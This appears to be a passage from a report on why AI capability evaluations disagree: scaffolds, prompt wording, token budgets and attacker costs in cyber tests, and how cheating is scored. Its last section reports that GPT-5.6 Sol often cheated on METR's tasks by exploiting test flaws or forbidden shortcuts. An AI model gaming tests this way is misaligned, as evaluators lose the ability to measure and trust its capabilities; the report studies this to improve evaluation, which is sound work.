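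A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, yet the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of those differences must come from chance, since each scaffold had one attempt per task. In cyber tests, *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) found that the best single scaffolds solved 15 of 33 challenges and four scaffolds together solved 17. Running four scaffolds also means making four attempts, so the extra attempts may explain some of the gain.

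The results from Rank and colleagues show that the choice of scaffold can change an evaluator's conclusion. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in Codex but only 7.7% in OpenCode, close to the 7.5% that the small models score with no further training. An evaluator who had used only OpenCode could have reported that the model was unable to do this kind of AI research. There was only one run in OpenCode, but the standard deviation between runs in Codex was 2.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

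### Why the findings differ

Long tasks magnify small differences between scaffolds. Suppose that any serious mistake ends an attempt, and that a better scaffold cuts the chance of such a mistake from 2% to 1% per step. The success rate then rises from 90% to 95% on a 5-step task, but from 36% to 61% on a 50-step task. An improvement that looks small on a short benchmark could therefore determine the result on a cyber range. Compaction is an extreme case because it makes no difference until the record of the attempt exceeds the model's context window.

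The effect of a scaffold also depends on the model's generation, although the evidence is mixed. Some of the largest gains were on older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scored from 33.6% to 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified depending on the scaffold. For the later Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%. Part of this narrowing may be a ceiling effect, since Epoch AI has estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks contain errors.

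CAIS found that the gap between scaffolds also shrank on a harder benchmark, from 25 points for GPT-5 to 4 for GPT-5.4. But it was still 12 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 15 for GPT-5.4 nano, so ability seems to matter more than release date. GPT-5.4 nano scored 52.1% in Codex, while the full GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in the bare terminal, so two evaluators using different scaffolds could have ranked the smaller model first.

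Prompts and scaffolds can also change the scores of strong models. Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of all on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted smaller gaps for more capable models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Stronger models varied less between scaffolds when the score counted tasks with at least 80% credit (correlation −0.73), but not when it counted only tasks with full credit (+0.16). *OfficePrism* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on office work in five scaffolds, each with two task packages, and its score ranged from 66.7% to 76.4%.

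Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from differences in the quality of the baseline. METR compared each product with a scaffold that already suited the model. In its preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. CAIS's baseline was a bare terminal. CORE-Agent was built when the best agents solved about 20% of CORE-Bench, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may now hold better models back. They don't hold back every model, since Opus 4.6 later scored 100% with CORE-Agent.

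A good baseline scaffold can be simple. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a score of about 74% on SWE-bench Verified for mini-SWE-agent and hypothesizes that extra complexity brings diminishing returns. A scaffold's name is also a poor guide to its quality. METR's version of ReAct was competitive with other scaffolds, but in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the ReAct version supplied with a customer service benchmark was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models. The largest gap there was 27 percentage points, which is only 4 of the 15 tasks.

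The findings of METR and Epoch AI also conflict less than they seem to, because METR measures time horizons and Epoch AI measures success rates. On METR's logistic curve with b = 1, a scaffold that doubles the time horizon raises the success rate from 50% to 67% on tasks at the old horizon. A difference that METR says "probably isn't huge" could therefore look large on SWE-bench Verified. The largest effect that Epoch AI reports for GPT-5 is 11 percentage points. An increase of that size, from 50% to 61%, would lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.6, which METR's comparison could miss.

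Epoch AI calls the scaffold the largest single influence on SWE-bench Verified scores, but adds that for open-weight models the choice of hosting company can matter even more.

### Prompt wording and answer format

Changing only the wording of a prompt, and not the loop or tools, now seems to matter little for reasoning models on plain question sets. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, the set of difficult science questions that CAISI also used. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. Older models were more sensitive to prompt changes. *The Wording Effect* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that formatting alone could move accuracy by tens of points.

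Wording matters more in agent tasks, because it can change what the agent tries. *CTFusion* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on capture-the-flag challenges. The number solved fell from 49 out of 360 to 35 when the prompt told the models to rely only on their own reasoning, not on prior knowledge of the challenge. If the two sets of results were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 10% of the time, though a task-by-task comparison could be more decisive. The instruction may have stopped the models from recalling published solutions, or discouraged them from using legitimate knowledge. An evaluator who adds such a line to prevent cheating could therefore report a lower ability than one who doesn't. METR (2026) also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

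The answer format can change which model comes first. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested open-weight models on 3,679 multiple-choice items in 26 configurations, which varied details such as whether the answer letters had brackets and how the software extracted the model's choice. Four models came first in at least one configuration. Google's gemma4-31b led in 16 and Alibaba's qwen3-14b in 8, usually by comfortable margins. On the items where neither model's answer ever changed, the two tied, so the paper concludes that the rankings come from items whose answers change with the configuration. That conclusion may overstate the problem, because the stable items could be the easy ones that every model gets right.

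Answer formatting can also affect scores in agent tests. METR found that its grader had rejected some correct answers from Claude Code and Codex because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs. If METR had not read the transcripts, it could have mistaken these formatting errors for a weakness in the scaffold. However, of the 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified, only one came from answer formatting and two from rounding.

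Evaluators can measure the effect of wording by rephrasing each question without changing its meaning and reporting the worst and best accuracy alongside the usual score, as in *The Wording Effect*. If another evaluator's result falls within that range, wording alone could explain the difference.

### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each

Some evaluators run every model in the same scaffold, so that differences in scores are more likely to come from the models. CAIS does this on SWE-Bench Pro with Terminus-2, a bare terminal. Epoch AI warns that customising scaffolds for each model risks tuning them to the test and makes direct comparisons difficult. Customising also takes time, and Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time horizon paper and did less for the others. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source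 Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) chose to test models without special prompts or scaffolds because nobody can try every technique on every model.

One argument for tailoring scaffolds to each model is that a standard scaffold can understate the danger, since an attacker has no reason to use one that suits other models. It may also be unfair, since Abbas and colleagues concede that a neutral-looking prompt may happen to favour some models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard began with standard scaffolds on the assumption that models and scaffolds were largely independent. After the CORE-Bench result, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* questioned that assumption and considered finding suitable scaffolds for particular models. Developers can now train a model to work well in their own product, which would make any shared scaffold less neutral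 over time.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* applies a version of this argument to METR. It contends that much of the practical progress during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR should test them. METR has done so, and its results count against the narrower claim that these products would greatly lengthen its time horizons. METR did not test people working alongside the agent, so its results don't rule out large gains in that setting.

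*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and scaffold and found that the best scaffold for a model depends on the task. It ran each task only once and did not fully match the settings, so some of the differences between tasks may be noise. But if the pattern is real, a scaffold that suits a model on software tasks could be a poor choice for testing it on cyber tasks.

Choosing the best of several scaffolds also inflates the score if the evaluator chooses after seeing the test results. Suppose three equally good scaffolds each make one attempt at the same 40 tasks, and run-to-run chance gives each score a standard error of 4.6 points. The highest score will then be about 4 points too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on separate practice tasks.

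OpenAI distinguishes strong elicitation from controlled comparison, which resolves much of the dispute. Tailoring the scaffold to each model is appropriate for judging whether a model is dangerous, and a shared set of scaffolds for ranking models. The shared set should include one scaffold from each developer. Starace points out that running even one alternative scaffold shows whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold. The alternative should get enough tokens, since Vats and Golev found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold.

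### Guidance from UK AISI and OpenAI

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, sets out how the institute looks for a model's best performance. The techniques include prompts that encourage planning, outside tools, choosing among several candidate answers, and groups of agents that criticise each other's work. The protocol is a checklist with three aims:

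- Scientific rigour. Researchers set a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do and run a pilot. They also guard against data leakage, which would let information from the test tasks influence the design of the scaffold.
- Shared knowledge. Researchers record results in a consistent format and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat them.
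- Craftsmanship. Researchers fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and try the prompting techniques that might help.

UK AISI also ties elicitation to the attacker's skill and resources. A novice may have only a simple prompt, while a well-funded group can write expert prompts and pay for many agents. Two evaluators assuming different attackers could both follow the protocol and get different scores. The protocol standardises how evaluators search for a good scaffold, but they can still settle on different ones. It also leaves some of the method to evolving norms among UK AISI's own staff, which another institute would find hard to copy.

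Older guidelines from METR (2024) are more specific about which failures to fix. If a failure is spurious, the evaluator can count the run as a success, patch it, or fix the cause and run it again. If a failure reflects a real limit of the agent, the evaluator should try to overcome it on practice tasks but not during the test itself. Evaluators who classify failures differently will get different scores from the same transcripts. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government institutes, leaves scaffold design to other documents, including METR's and NIST's.

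OpenAI asks evaluators to run a baseline in Codex, reasoning that users are likely to work through the same interface. This is a minimum, so evaluators can also use a better scaffold. OpenAI also gives them specific advice on getting the best performance from its models. If several evaluators ran the same tasks in Codex, they could also compare those results.

The evidence mostly supports the request. GPT models did better in Codex than in the alternatives that CAIS, Rank and colleagues, and Nadgir and colleagues tried. METR's comparison with Triframe is the exception, and it shows why Codex should be only the minimum. Codex is less suitable as a common scaffold for comparing companies' models because OpenAI has optimised it for its own, though OpenAI also suggests this use for coding agents. Claude models lost little or nothing in CAIS's bare terminal compared with Anthropic's published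 scores, while GPT models lost up to 25 points compared with Codex, so the choice between these two scaffolds could determine which company's models score higher. Evaluators should also state which version of Codex they ran, since the product keeps changing. Nadgir and colleagues used one version for GPT-5.1 and a later one for the other models in their repeated trials.

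## How compute budgets change results

Two evaluators who test the same checkpoint with the same scaffold can still get different scores if one lets the model work for longer. Evaluators usually set a token budget to limit test-time compute, the computing a model uses while working on a task. Some limit turns, hours or dollars instead. Published results often omit the limit. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 papers, system cards, leaderboards and company posts with results on seven benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget.

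### A score is one point on a curve

Suppose an evaluator records how many tokens the model had used each time an attempt succeeded. The success rate at any budget t is then

S(t) = (attempts that succeeded within t tokens) / (all attempts)

The published score is the value of S at the evaluator's token cap. S can only rise or stay level as the token budget grows, because an attempt that succeeds within 2 million tokens also succeeds within 50 million. If S is still rising at the cap, the score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens.

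A cap affects long tasks most. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* covers 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of UK AISI's own cyber tasks. For each task, it compares the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens that any tested agent needed. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens ≈ c × (human time)^a

where c is a constant and a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens. As an evaluator lowers the cap, the longest tasks go out of reach first, while the model can still finish the short ones. No model that UK AISI tested could complete the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens.

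Task length only loosely predicts how many tokens a model needs, though. UK AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens, but GPT-5.5 needed fewer than that for much longer ones. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it solved five of the six UK AISI cyber tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, succeeding on every attempt. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once UK AISI removed the cap, so the cap, not a lack of skill, caused its failures on that task.

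### What larger budgets revealed in cyber tests

UK AISI and Irregular each tested models released up to November 2025 on their own private cyber tasks with unusually large budgets: 50 million tokens per attempt at UK AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field. Success rates rose for older models too, but by less. The models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

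In UK AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens would add about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but would take 25 times as many additional tokens.

The two evaluators used different tasks and units, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence for the general pattern. The evidence for the size of the effect is weaker. UK AISI and Irregular warn that they made too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely. They also can't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, since both used compaction or something similar to keep long runs going.

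Larger token budgets also improve results on cyber ranges. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%. These gains are relative, so a 59% gain would take a model that averaged 10 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones to about 16. The tests of Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 also had a limit of 100 million tokens.

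A third group, the firm Lyptus Research, reported a similar effect on time horizons. Its estimate of GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon at 50% success rose from about 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

### One model, two verdicts

UK AISI and Irregular illustrate the risk with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Suppose two institutes test this model on the same 40 tasks, and a safety policy calls for stronger protections at a 20% success rate. The institute with the 2-million cap sees 2 successes and concludes that the model is well below the threshold, while the one with the 50-million cap sees 12 and concludes that it is above.

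A statistical test would confirm that the results differ. If the second institute's successes include both of the first's, the outcomes differ on 10 tasks, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The two institutes still agree about the model, because they measured two points on the same curve of success rate against compute.

If success rises with the logarithm of tokens, we can fill in the rest of the curve. Going from 2 million to 50 million is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds 25 / 4.6, or about 5.4 points:

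| Token budget | Expected success rate | Verdict with a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | Below |
| 10 million | 17% to 18% | Below |
| 14 million | 20% | At the threshold |
| 20 million | 23% | Above |
| 50 million | 30% | Above |
| 650 million | 50%, if the trend continues | Above |

The conclusion changes at a budget of about 14 million tokens. An institute that tested with 10 million tokens would therefore give the opposite advice from one that tested with 20 million, though both might call their budgets generous.

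The second institute can check whether the budget explains the gap by recalculating its score from its existing records, counting every success after 2 million tokens as a failure. If the result is close to 5%, the institutes agree. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares security agents by cost, treats this kind of comparison as the most credible evidence about budgets, because the model, tasks and attempts are the same.

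Estimating an agent's score at a small budget from the early part of a large-budget run may give too low a result. METR points out that an agent may work differently if it expects a large budget. An agent that expects 50 million tokens might spend the first 2 million exploring, and would then score lower at that point than an agent that knew it had only 2 million. METR recommends telling agents their budget, and adds that nobody knows how large this effect is in practice.

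The other weakness is that the method can't estimate results for budgets larger than the one used. The institute with the 2-million cap has no record of what would have happened beyond it. *Beyond Success Rate* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro gained almost nothing from a larger budget on Cybench. It warns against concluding that the model can't use more, because the original runs had such a low limit that there was little extra budget to analyse.

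### Seven benchmarks under one protocol

Most of this evidence is about cyber attacks. To find out whether budgets matter as much elsewhere, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models (Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five other benchmarks. They added UK AISI's existing results for ten models on capture-the-flag tasks and five models on The Last Ones, bringing the total to 12 models.

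Each model made five attempts per task under each of two feedback rules, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. An attempt could end early if another model judged that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. The table lists the average gain from raising the budget above the usual published level. Where that level is a range, the gain is measured from the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
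|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (work in a command line) | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
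| UK AISI capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | – | 50 million | Not calculated |
| The Last Ones | 1 | – | 100 million | Not calculated |

Gains on the first two benchmarks vary a lot around their averages. The margins, 10.4 and 11.0 points, are almost as large as the average gains. The study also uses only 12 FrontierMath tasks, so each is worth more than 8 points.

The budget still matters for software tasks, despite the small gains there. UK AISI's later post, which draws on the same research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The top of the usual range was already high enough to capture most of this improvement. Evaluators with budgets of 10 million and 16 million tokens should therefore get similar software scores, while an evaluator with 1 million could get a much lower one.

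Budgets also matter more for newer models. McFadyen and colleagues divided progress between model generations into three parts: how many tasks a model can solve in at least two attempts, how reliably it solves them, and how few tokens it needs. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks analyzed, which did not include The Last Ones. They were more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench, but used fewer tokens on only four. So most of the improvement came from solving more and harder tasks, which a small budget can hide. Two evaluators with different budgets could get matching scores for one model and very different scores for its successor, even if neither changed its methods.

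This pattern doesn't hold for every task. UK AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Why HealthBench levelled off

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. UK AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model giving medical advice in a conversation has nothing to test it against. McFadyen and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the benchmark may depend on knowledge, the grader may not reward further improvement, or the scaffold may be poorly suited to the benchmark.

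On HealthBench, performance rose by 14 points between the first submission and the best one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the plateau, because three submissions were enough for 90% of the gain, and three short answers would probably fit within the usual budget.

Part of the gain may also come from the grader. HealthBench gives partial credit, so the study counted an attempt as a success if its best answer scored at least 0.38. Scores from the grader, GPT-4o-mini, differed from those of two stronger models with a standard deviation of about 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they were as often too high as too low, but this doesn't hold when only the best of several scores counts, as it does for an average. If an answer deserves 0.25, errors of this size would lift it above 0.38 about 29% of the time. With ten such answers and independent errors,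 at least one would pass 97% of the time. The real effect should be smaller because errors on the same conversation are probably related, but HealthBench is still weak evidence that extra attempts make a model better at medicine.

### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a task can give the model one attempt of 10 million or ten attempts of 1 million. One long attempt lets the model explore, notice mistakes and build on what it has found. Several short ones give it a fresh start whenever it has gone down a wrong path. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each benchmark's full budget, counting a task as solved if any of the short attempts succeeded:

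| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts with the same total budget |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 66% | 72% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |

Splitting the budget across several attempts helped most on questions that a model can answer quickly. On tasks in a computer environment, ten attempts beat one only when the total budget was close to the maximum (at least 23 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro), because each attempt had to be long enough to make progress. The newest models gained least from splitting, and three of them did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt.

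A report that gives only "ten attempts" and "100 million tokens" is ambiguous, because the token limit could apply to each attempt or to all ten combined. On The Last Ones, UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt, so ten attempts could use a billion. Another evaluator might divide 100 million between ten attempts and get a much lower pass@10.

Whether repeated attempts are realistic depends on the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset from those that retain the effects of earlier attempts. An attacker reverse engineering a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, but one guessing passwords on a live website may lock the account after a few failures. For the second kind of target, the single-attempt success rate is the relevant figure,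 and pass@10 would overstate the danger.

### Whether the model learns that its answer is right

The two feedback rules in McFadyen and colleagues' study differed only in what happened after each submission. Under one rule, the model received a neutral message that the software had saved its answer, and had to judge for itself whether to continue. Under the other, it learned whether the answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. (On HealthBench it learned its score.)

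Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told which answers were wrong and 9 when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded on the other three benchmarks.

Even without feedback, the evaluator has to choose which answer counts. The main analysis gave credit if any submission was correct, which assumes that somebody can recognise the correct one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro scores didn't change, because the models kept their correct answers.

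In cyber tests, telling the model when it has succeeded is usually fair, since a real attacker knows when they have broken in. This would be harder to justify for biology questions, because a novice in a laboratory may not learn for weeks whether an answer was right. An evaluator who lets the model keep guessing until it is correct would be measuring an ability that the novice couldn't use.

### Effects on time horizons and trends

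In a later post, UK AISI recalculated the time horizons on its short cyber tasks for different token budgets. The best models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours at the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours at 50 million. For one recent model, the same change raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

The direction of this effect is well supported, but the 14-hour figure is uncertain. In May 2026, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. UK AISI wrote then that without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The later estimate uses a logistic curve with a penalty that limits extreme values. Unless UK AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation that depends partly on that penalty.

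When the budget rose 20-fold, the frontier horizon rose only about 7-fold. If tokens were the only obstacle, the power law for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens would predict at least a 20-fold increase in the horizon. Many failures on long tasks must therefore have other causes, such as a missing skill or an early mistake that the model never corrected.

The budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend at the frontier was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. UK AISI had earlier estimated, using the low cap, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would mean doubling about every 2.9 months, although the 60% figure and the 4.7-month estimate cover different periods. A government that planned its defences around the 4.7-month figure would expect a given level of danger much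 later than one that used the 2.9-month figure.

### How to tell whether a curve has flattened

If the curve is flat at the cap, a larger budget wouldn't change the score much, and two evaluators who both reached the flat part can ignore the difference between their budgets. McFadyen and colleagues test for this by measuring the gain over the last doubling:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain per doubling by log₁₀(2), or about 0.3, gives g, the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1. In the example with two verdicts, each doubling adds 5.4 points, so g is about 18 and the curve is still rising steeply.

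By this test, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six on TerminalBench at 10 million. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

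The test is very sensitive, because its threshold of 1 corresponds to a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes are enough to exceed the threshold, and on the 12 FrontierMath tasks one is enough. A result just above the threshold is therefore weak evidence of further growth. An evaluator who wants to rely on such a result should calculate an interval for g by resampling whole tasks.

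A curve can also look flat because attempts end before they reach the token cap. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the attempts without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and very few used up their tokens. Raising the cap couldn't have helped the attempts that ended in repetition, but a scaffold that pushed the model to try something new might have. Turn limits and timeouts can also produce a false plateau, so evaluators should report what ended the failed attempts.

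Evaluators can also wrongly conclude from a rising score that a larger budget would change the result. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR plotted the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code against the tokens used. The score was still rising at the end of the 8-million-token budget, but quadrupling the budget barely changed the time horizon. METR had considered that agents short of tokens might rush to submit their work, which would make the curve rise just before any cap. The safest check is to repeat part of the test with a much larger budget, as METR did.

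METR's result is also the main evidence that some software tasks gain less from large budgets than cyber tasks do. It covers one model in one scaffold, and 8 million tokens was already a large budget, but it is consistent with the small gains on SWE-Bench Pro above 16 million tokens. However, UK AISI cites a result from MirrorCode, Epoch AI's benchmark of rebuilding whole programs from scratch, where a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models couldn't. The gain from a larger budget probably depends more on the length of the task than on whether it is a software task.

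Extra spending doesn't guarantee success in security work either. In *Beyond Success Rate*, success on Cybench rose with both cost and token use, but on BOTS v1, another security benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at a lower cost than several lower-scoring models.

### Cost per success

When the curve is still rising, no single success rate describes the model well. Irregular has proposed reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose that tokens cost $1 per million and that every attempt uses its whole budget on one difficult task:

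| Budget per attempt | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | $2 | 1% | $200 |
| 10 million tokens | $10 | 12% | $83 |
| 50 million tokens | $50 | 30% | $167 |
| 100 million tokens | $100 | 33% | $303 |

The cost per success is lowest with a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt. At 2 million, the model almost never finishes, so the attacker pays for many failures. At 100 million, most of the extra money goes to attempts that had already gone wrong. UK AISI and Irregular both found that an intermediate budget gave the lowest cost per success on their difficult tasks.

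An attacker who can try repeatedly would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success. Five attempts of 10 million tokens each cost $50 in total and have a 47% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.88⁵), compared with 30% for one attempt of 50 million tokens at the same price. An attacker with only one chance would still prefer the longest attempt they could afford. So the budget with the lowest cost per success isn't necessarily the one that shows how dangerous the model is.

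Cost per success also lets a reader compare evaluators who used different budgets, if each calculates it at several points on the curve. It is undefined when there are no successes. If ten attempts at $50 each all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, so the evaluator can conclude only that a success probably costs more than $190.

### Matching the budget to the attacker

Large compute budgets are affordable for one attempt but expensive for a whole test. At UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and at most $60. With a budget of 1,000 turns, Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. At UK AISI's average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,500 per model. With a billion tokens per attempt at Opus 4.5's price on The Last Ones ($85 per 100 million tokens), the same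 test would cost about $300,000.

An attacker can spend less than an evaluator because they need only one success against one target, while the evaluator needs enough attempts at enough tasks to estimate a rate. An evaluator may therefore be unable to afford a budget per attempt that a criminal group could easily pay. UK AISI reports that a frontier model found a five-step attack through a misconfigured computer system for under £150 in tokens.

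This is the main argument for basing the budget on the attacker rather than on custom. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes this approach. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers, for example by adjusting test-time compute. An evaluator could report success rates for attackers with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000.

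Wei and colleagues argue that even this is incomplete, because an attacker can also spend money on improving the agent before the attack. A token budget for each attempt doesn't count that preparation. With a budget of eight hours on one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor, they raised an open-weight model's performance on a set of beginner hacking challenges by more than 40% relative to its starting level. Their methods included having the model revise its own prompts, redesign its scaffold and train on its successful attempts.

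A budget based on the attacker is hard to set because nobody knows what attackers will spend, and the amount changes as prices fall. Two evaluators could make different but reasonable assumptions and again reach different verdicts. They can avoid this if each runs fewer tasks at a very large budget and publishes the success rate at every budget up to that limit. Decision-makers can then look up the success rate for any attacker they are worried about, and evaluators can compare results at any budget they both covered.

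A low cap is still the right choice for tracking progress over several years. But an average attempt with 50 million tokens costs only $10, so a score capped at 2.5 million tokens is not a credible estimate of what an attacker could achieve. A safety policy shouldn't use that score to conclude that a model is below a threshold.

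## How scoring and cheating change results

Two evaluators can start from identical runs and still publish different numbers, because each has to decide which runs count as successes. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and found that the model often cheated, meaning that it gained credit through a flaw in the test or a forbidden shortcut. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon from the same runs in three ways:

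| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Unpublished |

The top of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, and it relied on other evidence to judge the model's risk.

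### Why the three estimates are so far apart

On METR's logistic curve with a slope of b = 1, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours correspond to success rates of 41%, 82% and 94% on 16-hour tasks. Between the first and last of these, the horizon grows 24-fold while the success rate slightly more than doubles. METR's fitted slope may differ, but at high success rates, a small change in the rate always means a large change in the horizon.

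METR also has few tasks long enough to measure a strong model's time horizon precisely. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. At six runs per task, that gives 30 runs. These runs are the most informative for a strong model, because a mix of successes and failures on long tasks shows where the success rate falls to 50%. Success on a ten-minute task shows only that the horizon is probably longer than ten minutes. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of the long tasks. It then had to extrapolate the curve from shorter tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

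Counting cheating runs as failures assumes that the model would have failed all of them if it had worked honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded in all of them, and leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well as in its honest runs. Evaluators make the same assumption when they leave out refusals. The 71-hour figure is too high if Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, and the 11.3-hour figure is too low if it took shortcuts on tasks that it could have solved honestly. The only way to find out is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

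Cheating had a smaller effect on METR's estimate for GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that the first-pass results implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, which fell to about 6 after human reviewers ruled out successes that came from cheating. How evaluators score cheating therefore also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon roughly doubles if cheating counts as failure and grows about 20-fold if it counts as success.

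How cheating is scored also changes the ranking of models. METR had earlier put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which The Decoder points out places Sol either slightly below it or far above it. Even the lower position is uncertain, because Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours includes 16.

### What evaluators count as cheating

Evaluators define cheating differently. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers actions outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden by the rules. CAISI's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. CAISI's *Background* explains that whether an action is cheating depends on the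 evaluator's intent, whether or not the prompt contained a rule against it.

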